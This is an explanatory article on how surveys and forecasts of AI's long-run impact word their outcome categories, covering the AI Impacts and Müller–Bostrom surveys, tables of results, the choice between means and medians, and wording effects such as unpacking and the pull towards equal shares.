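# Outcome categories in surveys and forecasts about AI's long-run impact

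## How the questions are built

Outcome categories are broad descriptions of the future, such as "on balance good" or "extremely bad", that researchers use to ask people how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will turn out for humanity. Respondents either choose one category or divide probability among several. Survey teams ask AI researchers and the public such questions, and forecasting panels and prediction websites use related ones. People mostly quote the answers as single figures, for example that the typical AI researcher sees a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. What such a figure means depends on the question's exact wording and on the kind of answer respondents could give.

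### The five-option question

Much of the evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts sends to people who publish at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers four waves of the survey, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. One question about long-run impact has been in the survey since 2016.

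AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the full questionnaire for that year, has the question on its own page. The page begins with a definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the instruction "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." Respondents then state how positive or negative they expect "the overall impact of this" to be "on humanity, in the long run", by giving a probability to each of five options. The best option is "Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" and the worst is "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Between them come "On balance good", "More or less neutral" and "On balance bad". Each option has a box that starts at 0%, and a running total underneath must reach 100%.

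Only the options at the two ends come with an example, so respondents must decide for themselves where "on balance good" stops and "extremely good" begins. The two examples also differ in kind, since extinction is a single, final event, whereas rapid growth in flourishing is a rate of change that could last ten years and then stop. Because the examples don't define the categories, someone who fears a permanent worldwide dictatorship that leaves everyone alive could reasonably put that future under "extremely bad" or "on balance bad". Katja Grace, who leads the survey, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it is not entirely clear which extremely bad outcomes respondents imagine, and some of them mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments.

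Two other terms in the question are undefined. "In the long run" could mean fifty years or a million. "Humanity" could mean the people alive when HLMI arrives or everyone who will ever live. A respondent who expects large gains for some countries and ruin for others has to decide, without guidance, how to weigh one against the other. The question also gives no baseline, so one respondent may compare the future with the present and another with a future without HLMI.

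### The HLMI condition

AI Impacts defines HLMI as existing "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as with serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". By this definition, HLMI could exist while most people still had their jobs, if someone could build the machines to replace them.

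AI Impacts and its collaborators deliberately set this bar higher than an earlier survey had. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the paper on the 2016 wave, started from the definition in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which was put to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. That definition required only machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) kept the five options almost word for word in a 2019 survey but used a different threshold for most of its sample: machines that collectively outperform the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Different surveys therefore attach the same five options to different conditions, since machines that can do 90% of paid work may still be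 unable to do the rest.

Because respondents are told to assume that HLMI exists, their answers are conditional probabilities. Someone who thinks HLMI is nearly certain by 2040 can give the same answers as someone who doubts that anybody will ever build it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He objected that many of them come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and the article gives the instruction to assume HLMI as an example.

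Respondents can answer a question that assumes HLMI without believing HLMI will happen, so the condition alone does not make their answers invalid. Dietterich's complaint applies more to how people use the answers. When others repeat a 5% chance of disaster given HLMI, they tend to drop the condition, which makes it look like a 5% chance of disaster overall. Respondents who consider HLMI impossible also have no box for that view and can only mention it in the optional comment field.

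### The extinction-or-disempowerment question

AI Impacts added a more direct question in 2022 because "extremely bad" was vague. Respondents type in the probability, as a percentage, that "future AI advances" will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Others, chosen at random, get a version about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same result. In 2023, AI Impacts added a third version limited to the next 100 years.

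Grace explains that she and her colleagues went beyond literal extinction because they wanted to cover any scenario that is effectively the end of humanity, including ones with survivors. As a result, readers can't tell from an answer how much of the probability is for extinction and how much is for disempowerment, and respondents may think of quite different causes for the two.

This question has no HLMI condition, so its answers need not match those to the five-option question even from a perfectly consistent person. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *H* for the event that HLMI exists at some point. Then

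P(*X*) = P(*H*) × P(*X* given *H*) + P(not *H*) × P(*X* given not *H*).

Suppose a researcher thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of ever existing and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, and that weaker AI could never cause one. If the "extremely bad" category covers only catastrophes of this kind, the researcher should put 10% on it and answer 5% to the direct question. The two answers are consistent and differ only because the researcher is unsure whether HLMI will ever exist. In practice, the two questions produce similar medians.

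### Five answer formats

Questions about AI's long-run impact mostly use one of five formats.

- Dividing 100% among categories, as in the five-option question. This records how a respondent's uncertainty spreads over good and bad futures at the same time, but not which futures the respondent has put inside each category.
- Giving one probability for one event, as in the extinction-or-disempowerment question. This records how likely the respondent thinks that event is and nothing about the rest: a person who answers 5% may expect the other 95% to be wonderful or miserable.
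- Picking a single category. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), for instance, some respondents judged an argument that AI could soon speed up technological progress tenfold by ticking one of five bands, from "Quite unlikely (0-20%)" to "Quite likely (81-100%)". A single tick records the view a respondent leans to, but when the options are plain words such as "good" and "bad" it cannot separate someone who is 45% confident from someone who is 95% confident.
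- Rating agreement or concern. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had 1,345 respondents rate how much concern eleven scenarios deserve, among them worse inequality and AI-made misinformation. Ratings like these put worries in order, but as the paper itself acknowledges, a high one may mean that a scenario is likely, that it would be disastrous, or both.
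- Forecasting a measurable threshold. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes a forecast of when an AI model will reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Events can prove such a forecast right or wrong, but the format only works for things that somebody can measure, and it does not record whether the respondent would welcome the result.

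The way people enter their answers can also affect the average. AI Impacts lets people type any number in reply to the extinction-or-disempowerment question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard University event, adapted the question to offer ranges instead, and an answer of 40% to 60% counted as 50% in the average. The study lists this difference as one of several reasons to be cautious when comparing its audience with AI Impacts' researchers.

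A blank followed by a percent sign can distort answers, because people tend to think of whole numbers when they see one. Grace suspects that many of the 0% and 1% answers in her survey stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but she finds it much harder to believe that people who answered 5% meant something that small.

### Means and medians

Whatever the question format, researchers have to reduce hundreds of answers to one number, usually the mean or the median. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted by size. The choice makes a large difference for the five-option question, as an invented survey with three respondents shows.

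| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 45% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| On balance good | 30% | 35% | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 30% | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 20% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 0% | 5% | 55% | 5% | 20% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

Each respondent's answers add to 100%, and so do the five means. The five medians add to 75%, because the person in the middle changes from row to row. Ben is in the middle on "extremely good", Ana on "on balance good" and Chloe on "on balance bad", so the column of medians is not one typical person's forecast. Medians from real surveys can also fall short of 100%, and those that AI Impacts published for its 2023 wave happen to add to 75% too.

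If Chloe, the very worried respondent, had put 10% on "extremely bad" and moved the other 45 points elsewhere, the mean for that row would have fallen from 20% to 5%, while the median would have stayed at 5%. Many researchers prefer medians because extreme answers affect them less, and Zhang and colleagues cite this in explaining how they combined their respondents' forecasts of when HLMI will arrive. But a median of 5% could come from a group in which nobody goes above 6% or from one in which a third of the members think disaster is more likely than not. To learn about the worried minority, one needs the mean or, better, the share of respondents above some level such as 10%.

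Medians can also be misread. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) warns that "median 5%" means the researcher with the middle answer sees a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, not that 5% of researchers expect one.

Some researchers combine the five categories into a single score. Zhang and colleagues computed an expected value for the impact of HLMI, which fell between neutral and "on balance good". This calculation needs a number for every category, and the respondents did not supply those numbers. With scores of +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2, the means in the table give a total of 0.1. If extinction is scored as ten times as bad as an "on balance bad" outcome, the last score becomes −10 and the total falls to −1.5.

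### Why the lists are short

The most obvious reason to use few categories is to save respondents time. The 2016 survey took 12 minutes, and its designers kept it short partly so that people without strong views would finish it. The 2022 version took around 15 minutes. To fit more questions into that time, AI Impacts shows most questions to only a random fraction of respondents, from 5% to 50% depending on the question. Dividing 100% among five categories requires respondents to enter five numbers and check the total, and doing the same with twenty would take up a good part of the 15 minutes.

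Designers also want to compare results across years, so they have a reason to keep a short list unchanged. When Grace and her colleagues wanted to know what respondents meant by "extremely bad", they added the separate extinction-or-disempowerment question rather than splitting that option into extinction and other disasters, and the five options kept their 2016 wording.

The subject itself is the main limit on how detailed the categories can be. A finer list would need descriptions of particular futures, with their governments, economies and technologies, after machines have overtaken people at every task. Nobody can write those with much confidence, and AI Impacts asks its respondents only for their "current best guesses". Broad labels cover every possible future, since any future is good, bad or close to neutral, whereas a list of concrete scenarios would always need an "other" category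 for those its designers hadn't imagined. The number of categories can also affect the answers, because people tend to assign some probability to each one.

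## Researcher surveys that use the five-option question

Six surveys of AI researchers used the five-option question between 2012 and 2024. Müller and Bostrom ran the first in 2012 and 2013, Grace and colleagues the second in 2016, and Zhang and colleagues the third in 2019. AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

| Survey | People asked | Answers | Words after "extremely bad" | Average | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
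|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Philosophy of AI conference | 43 | existential catastrophe | Mean | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| Müller and Bostrom | AGI conferences | 72 | existential catastrophe | Mean | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Müller and Bostrom | Greek AI association | 26 | existential catastrophe | Mean | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Müller and Bostrom | 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | existential catastrophe | Mean | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
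| Müller and Bostrom | All four groups | 170 | existential catastrophe | Mean | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | e.g. human extinction | Median | 20% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences, plus people from the 2016 survey | 373 | e.g. human extinction | Median | 20% | 27% | 16% | 10% | 2% |
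| AI Impacts, 2022 | Authors at two venues | 738 | e.g. human extinction | Median | – | – | – | – | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | e.g. human extinction | Median | – | – | – | – | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Authors at six venues | 1,580 | e.g. human extinction | – | – | – | – | – | – |

A dash means that the table has no figure for that category, though AI Impacts may have published one. The figures from 2012 and 2013 are means and the later ones are medians, so the 18% in the fifth row and the 5% in the sixth are not directly comparable. The 2019 row counts the 373 people who answered this question, whereas the other rows give totals for the whole survey. The difference should be small for AI Impacts' waves, because AI Impacts puts this question to every respondent.

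### Four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013

In 1973, the AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Müller and Bostrom cite. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie asked separately about possible benefits, such as industrial spin-offs. The five options that Müller and Bostrom used forty years later covered both good and bad outcomes in one question.

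Müller and Bostrom emailed about 550 people in four groups. The first group had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organised. Most did theoretical work, and many were critical of claims that progress in AI would be easy. The second had attended two meetings in Oxford in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broad rather than specialised abilities. The third was the membership of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers. The fourth was the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, who were older than the average academic and often American.

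Müller and Bostrom tried to keep the questionnaire neutral. They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" because existing terms, such as "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence", would have linked the survey to one camp. But their names were on the invitation, which also mentioned Bostrom's upcoming book on superintelligence. People in the first two groups had attended conferences that the pair organised or hosted, so they knew who was running the survey.

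The order of the questions probably mattered too. Just before the five options, respondents estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and within thirty years. Müller and Bostrom present the five-option results under the heading "The impact of superintelligence", although the question mentions only HLMI. Respondents who expected superintelligence to follow quickly would have had it in mind when dividing up the 100%, while others might have pictured machines roughly as capable as people.

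On that earlier question, the median AGI attendee gave a 90% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI. The median was 60% in the philosophy group, 55% in the Greek association and 50% among the most-cited authors.

This may explain why the AGI attendees put so much probability on the two ends of the scale, since a middling result is harder to imagine if machines are going to become far more capable than any human. On average they gave 52% to the two extreme outcomes and only 12% to "more or less neutral". The most-cited authors gave 28% to the extremes and put their largest share, 40%, on "on balance good".

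Müller and Bostrom describe the main split as one between "theoretical" groups (the philosophy and AGI conferences) and "technical" groups (the Greek association and the most-cited authors). This split holds for the bad outcomes, where "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" add up to 35% for the philosophy group and 36% for the AGI group, compared with 19% for the Greek association and 21% for the most-cited authors.

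The split between theoretical and technical groups does not hold for the good outcomes. The Greek researchers and the AGI attendees gave the highest shares to "extremely good", at 31% and 28%, while the philosophy group gave the lowest, at 17%. The label "theoretical" is also odd for the AGI attendees, since Müller and Bostrom report that the vast majority of them did technical work. Their commitment to building general AI more likely sets them apart. The philosophy group, many of whom doubted that progress would be easy, gave nearly the same total to bad outcomes as the AGI attendees, but with fewer extreme answers and almost twice as much probability on "neutral".

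In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom write that experts see about a one in three chance that the development turns out bad or extremely bad. That estimate comes from the pooled row of the table, where the two bad categories add to 31%. The AGI attendees supplied 72 of the 170 answers, so they influenced the pooled figure more than any other group. The total would be 28% if each group counted equally, and about 20% if only the two technical groups counted.

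A single answer can also noticeably shift the mean of a smaller group. With 26 answers, changing one from 0% to 100% on a category moves the mean by almost four points. Müller and Bostrom give standard deviations for their questions about dates but not for this one, so a reader cannot tell how much of the AGI group's 24% came from a few very worried people. They also counted anyone who belonged to two groups once in each, so the 170 answers came from somewhat fewer than 170 people.

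When asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 17.8% of respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". If they also answered the five-option question, they were judging the consequences of something they considered impossible.

The worst category in this survey was "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Bostrom uses "existential catastrophe" to mean the extinction of humanity or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential, so the term covers some futures in which people survive. Without an "e.g.", the words in brackets look like a definition of the category. From 2016 on, the brackets read "e.g. human extinction", which makes extinction only an example. "Extremely good" had no words in brackets in 2012 and 2013.

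### Conference authors in 2016

Grace and colleagues wanted a sample closer to the working field, so they contacted all 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. Of these, 352 answered between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Most worked in universities. They came from 43 countries, and half had been in the field for six years or less, so this group was much younger than the 100 most-cited authors in the earlier survey.

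The team developed its questions through interviews with machine-learning researchers. The question about HLMI's impact followed questions about when HLMI would arrive and three about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that can do AI research quickly become vastly better than humans at everything. As in Müller and Bostrom's survey, respondents had therefore already thought about very fast change before they reached the five options. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks two years after HLMI, and a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up explosively in that time.

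The median answers to the five-option question were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for "more or less neutral", 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad". Grace and colleagues summarize the result by saying that researchers see HLMI as likely to have positive outcomes, though catastrophic risks are possible. Adding the two good medians (45%) or the two bad ones (15%) doesn't necessarily give the median probability of a good or bad outcome overall, because the median of a total can differ from the total of the medians.

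The five medians add to 80%, 20 points less than the five means, which must add to 100%. The difference comes from people who put far more on some category than the middle respondent did. The medians alone don't show whether these people were mostly optimists or mostly pessimists, and therefore don't show how worried the group was on average.

Although the median probability for the worst outcome was only 5%, 48% of respondents in the same survey wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, and only 12% wanted it to give less. These results are broadly consistent, because a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction is a large risk by the standards of most safety work.

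### The 2019 survey

Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences. They also recontacted the 352 people who had answered in 2016, and 84 of them replied. Most answers arrived in September and October 2019. A technical error had left out some questions for part of the sample, so the team sent a corrected version in March 2020. In total, 373 people answered the question about HLMI's long-run impact.

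New respondents answered the five-option question using the lower threshold of 90% of economically relevant tasks, while returning respondents kept the 2016 definition of HLMI. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in how good the two groups expected the outcome to be, so they combined the answers.

This is weak evidence that the exact definition of HLMI doesn't matter much for the five options. The returning group had at most 84 people, so a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The returning respondents also differed from the other group because they had published three years earlier and had agreed to take the survey a second time. A cleaner test would assign the two definitions at random.

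The 2019 medians for the first four categories were 20%, 27%, 16% and 10%, close to those of 2016. The median for "extremely bad" was 2%, compared with 5% in 2016 and in AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 waves. Judging by these medians alone, researchers in 2019 seem less than half as worried as those surveyed before and after.

A median can fall that far without much change in opinion, because most people type round numbers. Suppose, to simplify, that 194 of the 373 respondents had typed 5% or more for "extremely bad" and the other 179 had typed 2% or less. The median, the 187th answer from the bottom, would be 5%. If ten people had typed 2% instead of 5%, the median would have dropped to 2%, while the mean would have fallen by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

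Zhang and colleagues computed a single score for each survey, with 1 meaning "on balance good" and 0 meaning "more or less neutral". The score was 0.52 for the 2016 survey and 0.59 for their own. The increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and they describe the results of the two surveys as consistent.

### What the scores imply about the averages

The scores make it possible to estimate something that the medians leave out. Assume that the scale continues evenly, so that "extremely good" scores 2, "on balance bad" scores −1 and "extremely bad" scores −2, and that the published score is an average over respondents. The 2016 medians alone would then give

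2 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.25 + 0 × 0.20 − 1 × 0.10 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.45.

The actual score was 0.52, so the 20 points missing from the medians must add 0.07 to the 0.45 that the medians give. If all 20 belonged to "extremely bad", they would subtract 0.40 and leave a score of only 0.05. A substantial share of them must therefore belong to the good categories.

The same reasoning gives a rough upper limit for the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome in 2016. If no category's mean is lower than its median, the share for "extremely bad" is largest when the 20 missing points are split between the two ends of the scale, with about 12 going to "extremely good" and 8 to "extremely bad". The mean for "extremely bad" is then at most about 13%. The limit could be somewhat higher if some category's mean was below its median.

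The 2019 medians add to 75%, which is 25 points short of 100%. The calculation again gives a limit of about 13%, even though the median fell from 5% to 2%.

Both limits are below the 18% mean for Müller and Bostrom's four groups combined, but well above the 6% and 8% means for their two technical groups. On this evidence, the conference authors surveyed in 2016 and 2019 were on average less worried than the pooled experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013, even though the comparison mixes means and medians.

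Scoring Müller and Bostrom's means in the same way points to the same conclusion. The scores are 0.05 for the philosophy group, 0.21 for the AGI group, 0.51 for the most-cited authors and 0.67 for the Greek association, with a pooled score of 0.27. The two technical groups, the most-cited authors and the Greek association, are close to the conference authors' scores of 0.52 and 0.59, and the other two are far below. Much of the gap between the pooled result and the later surveys is probably due to who was sampled, since Müller and Bostrom recruited most of their respondents at meetings about the theory of AI or about building general AI.

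The comparison is limited because the label of the worst category and the definition of HLMI also changed between the surveys. The evenly spaced scale matters too, because the AGI group would fall furthest behind on a scale that gave "extremely bad" a lower score.

### The waves of 2022, 2023 and 2024

AI Impacts asked the question again in 2022, with 738 respondents who had published at two AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to "extremely bad", the same as in 2016. Its first post on the results, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, covered only a small part of the questionnaire. Grace later called the post terse, and AI Impacts suggests in its FAQ that the brief description may have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

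AI Impacts ran the next wave fourteen months later, in October 2023. It left almost all of the questions from 2016 and 2022 unchanged but recruited from six venues instead of two. The number of respondents rose to 2,778, and AI Impacts describes the survey as probably the biggest of AI researchers up to then. The median probability for "extremely bad" was again 5%. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones.

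AI Impacts collected answers for the latest wave in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Of the 2,052 people who replied, AI Impacts kept 1,580 after removing those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its list of waves shows 2,778 respondents for the year before.

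Portfolio.hu reports no 2024 results from the five-option question. Its figures for catastrophic outcomes come from the extinction-or-disempowerment question, for which the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. That increase cannot be used to fill the empty row in the table, because a researcher could have become more worried about disempowerment by systems short of HLMI without changing any of the numbers they gave for the five options.

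The researchers who ran the 2024 wave also think it probably underrepresents people at the companies building the most advanced AI systems. Those companies have published less and less in recent years at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample, so the survey reaches fewer of their staff. It is hard to guess whether this makes the answers more or less pessimistic, since people who build the most capable systems may both know more about the dangers and have more reason to expect a good result.

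## Experiments on wording and on lists of categories

When researchers change a question between surveys, the answers may change because of the new wording or because different people responded. For some topics, AI Impacts avoids this problem by writing several versions of a question and randomly assigning each to part of the same year's sample. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance could explain, the difference can be attributed to the wording.

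### Three versions of the extinction question

Grace added the extinction-or-disempowerment question to clarify what "extremely bad" meant. The question has three versions, and each respondent sees one. The general version is about "future AI advances", the control version is about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the 100-year version adds a time limit to the general one. In 2023, about half the respondents got the general version and about a quarter got each of the others.

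| Version | Wave | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 5% |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| General | 2024 | – | 18.3% | 10% |
| Control | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 10% |
| Control | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| 100-year | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| All three together | 2024 | 1,489 | 18.2% | – |

Grace and colleagues published the figures for 2022 and 2023. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), which gives separate results only for the general version. The mean across all three versions is almost the same as the mean for the general one, so the other two must also average about 18% between them.

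The means are roughly two to three times the medians because a minority of respondents give very high numbers. In 2024, 51% of people who answered any version gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The time limit made little difference. In 2023, the mean for the 100-year version was 1.8 percentage points below the mean for the general version, a gap small enough to be due to chance. If respondents took the limit into account, the two means imply that almost nine tenths of the risk falls within the next century. But the means would also be similar if most respondents had overlooked the words "within the next 100 years".

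AI Impacts uses the 100-year answers as a floor, because a 5% chance within a century implies at least a 5% chance for all time. This reasoning holds for any one consistent person, but different people answered the two versions. Applying it across groups assumes that groups give higher numbers to broader events. That assumption failed for the control version, where the broader event got the lower number.

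### Why losing control got the higher number

The general version covers every way that AI advances could wipe out humanity. These include humans losing control of AI systems, which is the only case the control version covers, and others such as a war fought with weapons that AI helped to design. The probability of the general version should therefore be at least as high. Yet the control version had a median of 10% in both 2022 and 2023, against 5% for the general version.

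In AI Impacts' first post on the 2022 wave, Grace called this weird and suggested that it might be an accident. Different people had answered the two versions, and the median was near the boundary between answers of 5% and 10%, where a few round-number answers can double it. Such answers could also have produced the low median of 2019.

The 2023 results support her on this point. Between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave 10% or more, depending on the version. Only the control version had a median of 10%, so the 51.4% must be its figure. That is about 340 of 661 people, and if ten or so of them had typed 5% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%. A similarly small shift in answers probably explains why the general version's median doubled in 2024 although its mean rose by only about two points.

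The difference in means is harder to attribute to chance. In 2022, the control version's mean was 4.8 points higher than the general version's. With about 150 people in each group and answers this spread out, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in twelve, so Grace's caution was reasonable. In 2023, the gap was 3.2 points in the same direction. With 1,982 people answering one version or the other, a gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. The wording probably affects answers, but much less than the doubled median suggests.

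One possible explanation is unpacking. "Future AI advances" leaves respondents to imagine how AI could end humanity, while the control version names a cause. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found a similar effect when they asked one group to estimate the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than a thousand people, and another group to estimate the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood. The earthquake version got higher estimates, 3.1% against 2.2% on average, although every such flood would also count in the broader version. As in the AI survey, each group saw only one version, so nobody could notice the inconsistency.

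Another possibility is that respondents read the control version as a conditional question. The phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" can sound as if the inability is already a fact. Someone who reads it that way estimates how likely extinction is once humans have lost control, and leaves out the chance that they never lose it. Their higher estimate answers a different question, so it isn't a mistake about probability.

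Unpacking and the conditional reading would produce the same pattern, so the published figures can't be used to tell them apart. AI Impacts could test between them by asking some respondents for two probabilities, the chance that humans lose control and the chance of catastrophe if they do. If the product of the two were well below the usual answers to the loss-of-control question, that would be evidence for the conditional reading.

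### Other wording effects in the same survey

Random assignment has also been used to test the wording of other questions. In 2023, some respondents saw a definition of AI safety research with one extra example, about reducing bias in AI models, but they gave the same answers as everyone else about how much society should prioritise such research. The way respondents had to express a forecast made a large difference. Those who named the year in which the chance of HLMI would reach 50% put that year 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed dates put it 34 years away. The same effect had appeared in 2016 and 2022.

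The largest gap is between HLMI and "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the 2024 wave, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of full automation by 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the two dates are so far apart.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the equivalent 69-year gap from 2023 as evidence of framing effects. But it describes HLMI as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is Müller and Bostrom's less demanding definition. Under that definition, much of the gap would reflect a real difference in difficulty between the two events. The gap is puzzling because AI Impacts' HLMI requires machines to do every task, which should be about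 as hard as doing every occupation.

AI Impacts also has people think aloud while taking drafts of the survey, to find out how they interpret each question. This can catch misread phrases, but it is less likely to catch influences on their numerical answers that they don't notice. Psychologists have found several such influences in the laboratory.

### Causes that people forget

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied what happens when a list leaves things out. A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to trace a failure to its possible causes. Participants saw a tree for a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many of every 100 such failures each branch would account for. The full tree had six named causes, such as a weak battery or a fault in the fuel system, and a seventh branch for "all other problems".

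Other participants got a tree with three of the named causes removed. A consistent person would add the probability of the missing causes to "all other problems", since a car can still fail for those reasons. With the full tree, participants gave 7.8% to "all other problems" and a total of 39% to the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. When those three causes were missing, "all other problems" should have received about 47%, but participants gave it 14%. When the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems were missing instead, it should have received 61%, but participants gave it 23%.

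Most of the probability of the omitted causes went to the causes that were still listed. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%. Experienced car mechanics also gave too little probability to "all other problems".

The five-option question needs no catch-all, but a similar effect could occur within a category. The only example given for "extremely bad" is human extinction, so a respondent may overlook permanent dictatorship or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. If so, the answers for "extremely bad" would be lower than if the questionnaire had also named those futures.

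Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, turned findings of this kind into a general account. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain amount of "support", meaning roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is then

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s stands for support. If someone splits A into two parts that don't overlap, A₁ and A₂, the theory assumes that

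s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

The parts of a category together get at least as much support as the whole category, because naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes those possibilities more vivid.

In one of their studies, Stanford students judged how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a given cause. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave an average of 58%. When heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were judged separately, the averages were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. Unnatural causes showed the same pattern, with 32% for the whole and 53% for the sum of the parts. The future after HLMI is much less familiar than these ordinary, well-documented events, so people probably overlook more of it.

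AI Impacts' direct question names both extinction and disempowerment, while the worst option in its five-option question names only extinction. Support theory therefore suggests that the direct question should get higher answers, and in 2023 its means were between 14.4% and 19.4%, against 9% for "extremely bad". But if only HLMI could cause such a catastrophe, the five-option question should logically get higher answers, because it asks respondents to assume that HLMI exists.

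Grace and colleagues emphasise how close the medians are, and infer that most of the probability respondents gave to "extremely bad" was for extinction or something equally severe. The means make that inference less secure, because the worried minority answered the two questions quite differently. Some may have put a disempowered but comfortable humanity under "on balance bad", and others may fear AI systems that fall well short of HLMI. Unpacking and the number of answers offered may also have contributed to the difference.

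### The pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argued that forgotten causes are only part of the explanation. They found a similar bias with ranges of a single quantity. People gave more probability to a part of the scale when researchers divided it into more ranges, even though a range such as "between 400 and 600" is hard to misunderstand and people know that numbers outside it exist.

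They argue that the bias arises because people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little towards what they believe. They tested this in five studies. People who knew more about the subject showed a smaller bias, but it still appeared among leading experts in decision analysis, who advise others on how to estimate probabilities.

A simple version of this idea treats each answer as a weighted average. If the list has *n* categories, the respondent's real belief about one of them is *b*, and the pull towards equal shares has a weight λ (the Greek letter lambda) between 0 and 1, the answer is

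λ × (1/*n*) + (1 − λ) × *b*.

With a weight of 0, people report exactly what they believe, and with a weight of 1, they ignore their beliefs and divide 100% evenly among the categories. The table shows what a researcher who believes the worst outcome has a 2% chance would report for lists of different lengths.

| Categories in the list | Equal share | Answer if λ is 10% | Answer if λ is one sixth | Answer if λ is 30% |
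|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 6.8% | 10.0% | 16.4% |
| Three | 33.3% | 5.1% | 7.2% | 11.4% |
| Five | 20% | 3.8% | 5.0% | 7.4% |

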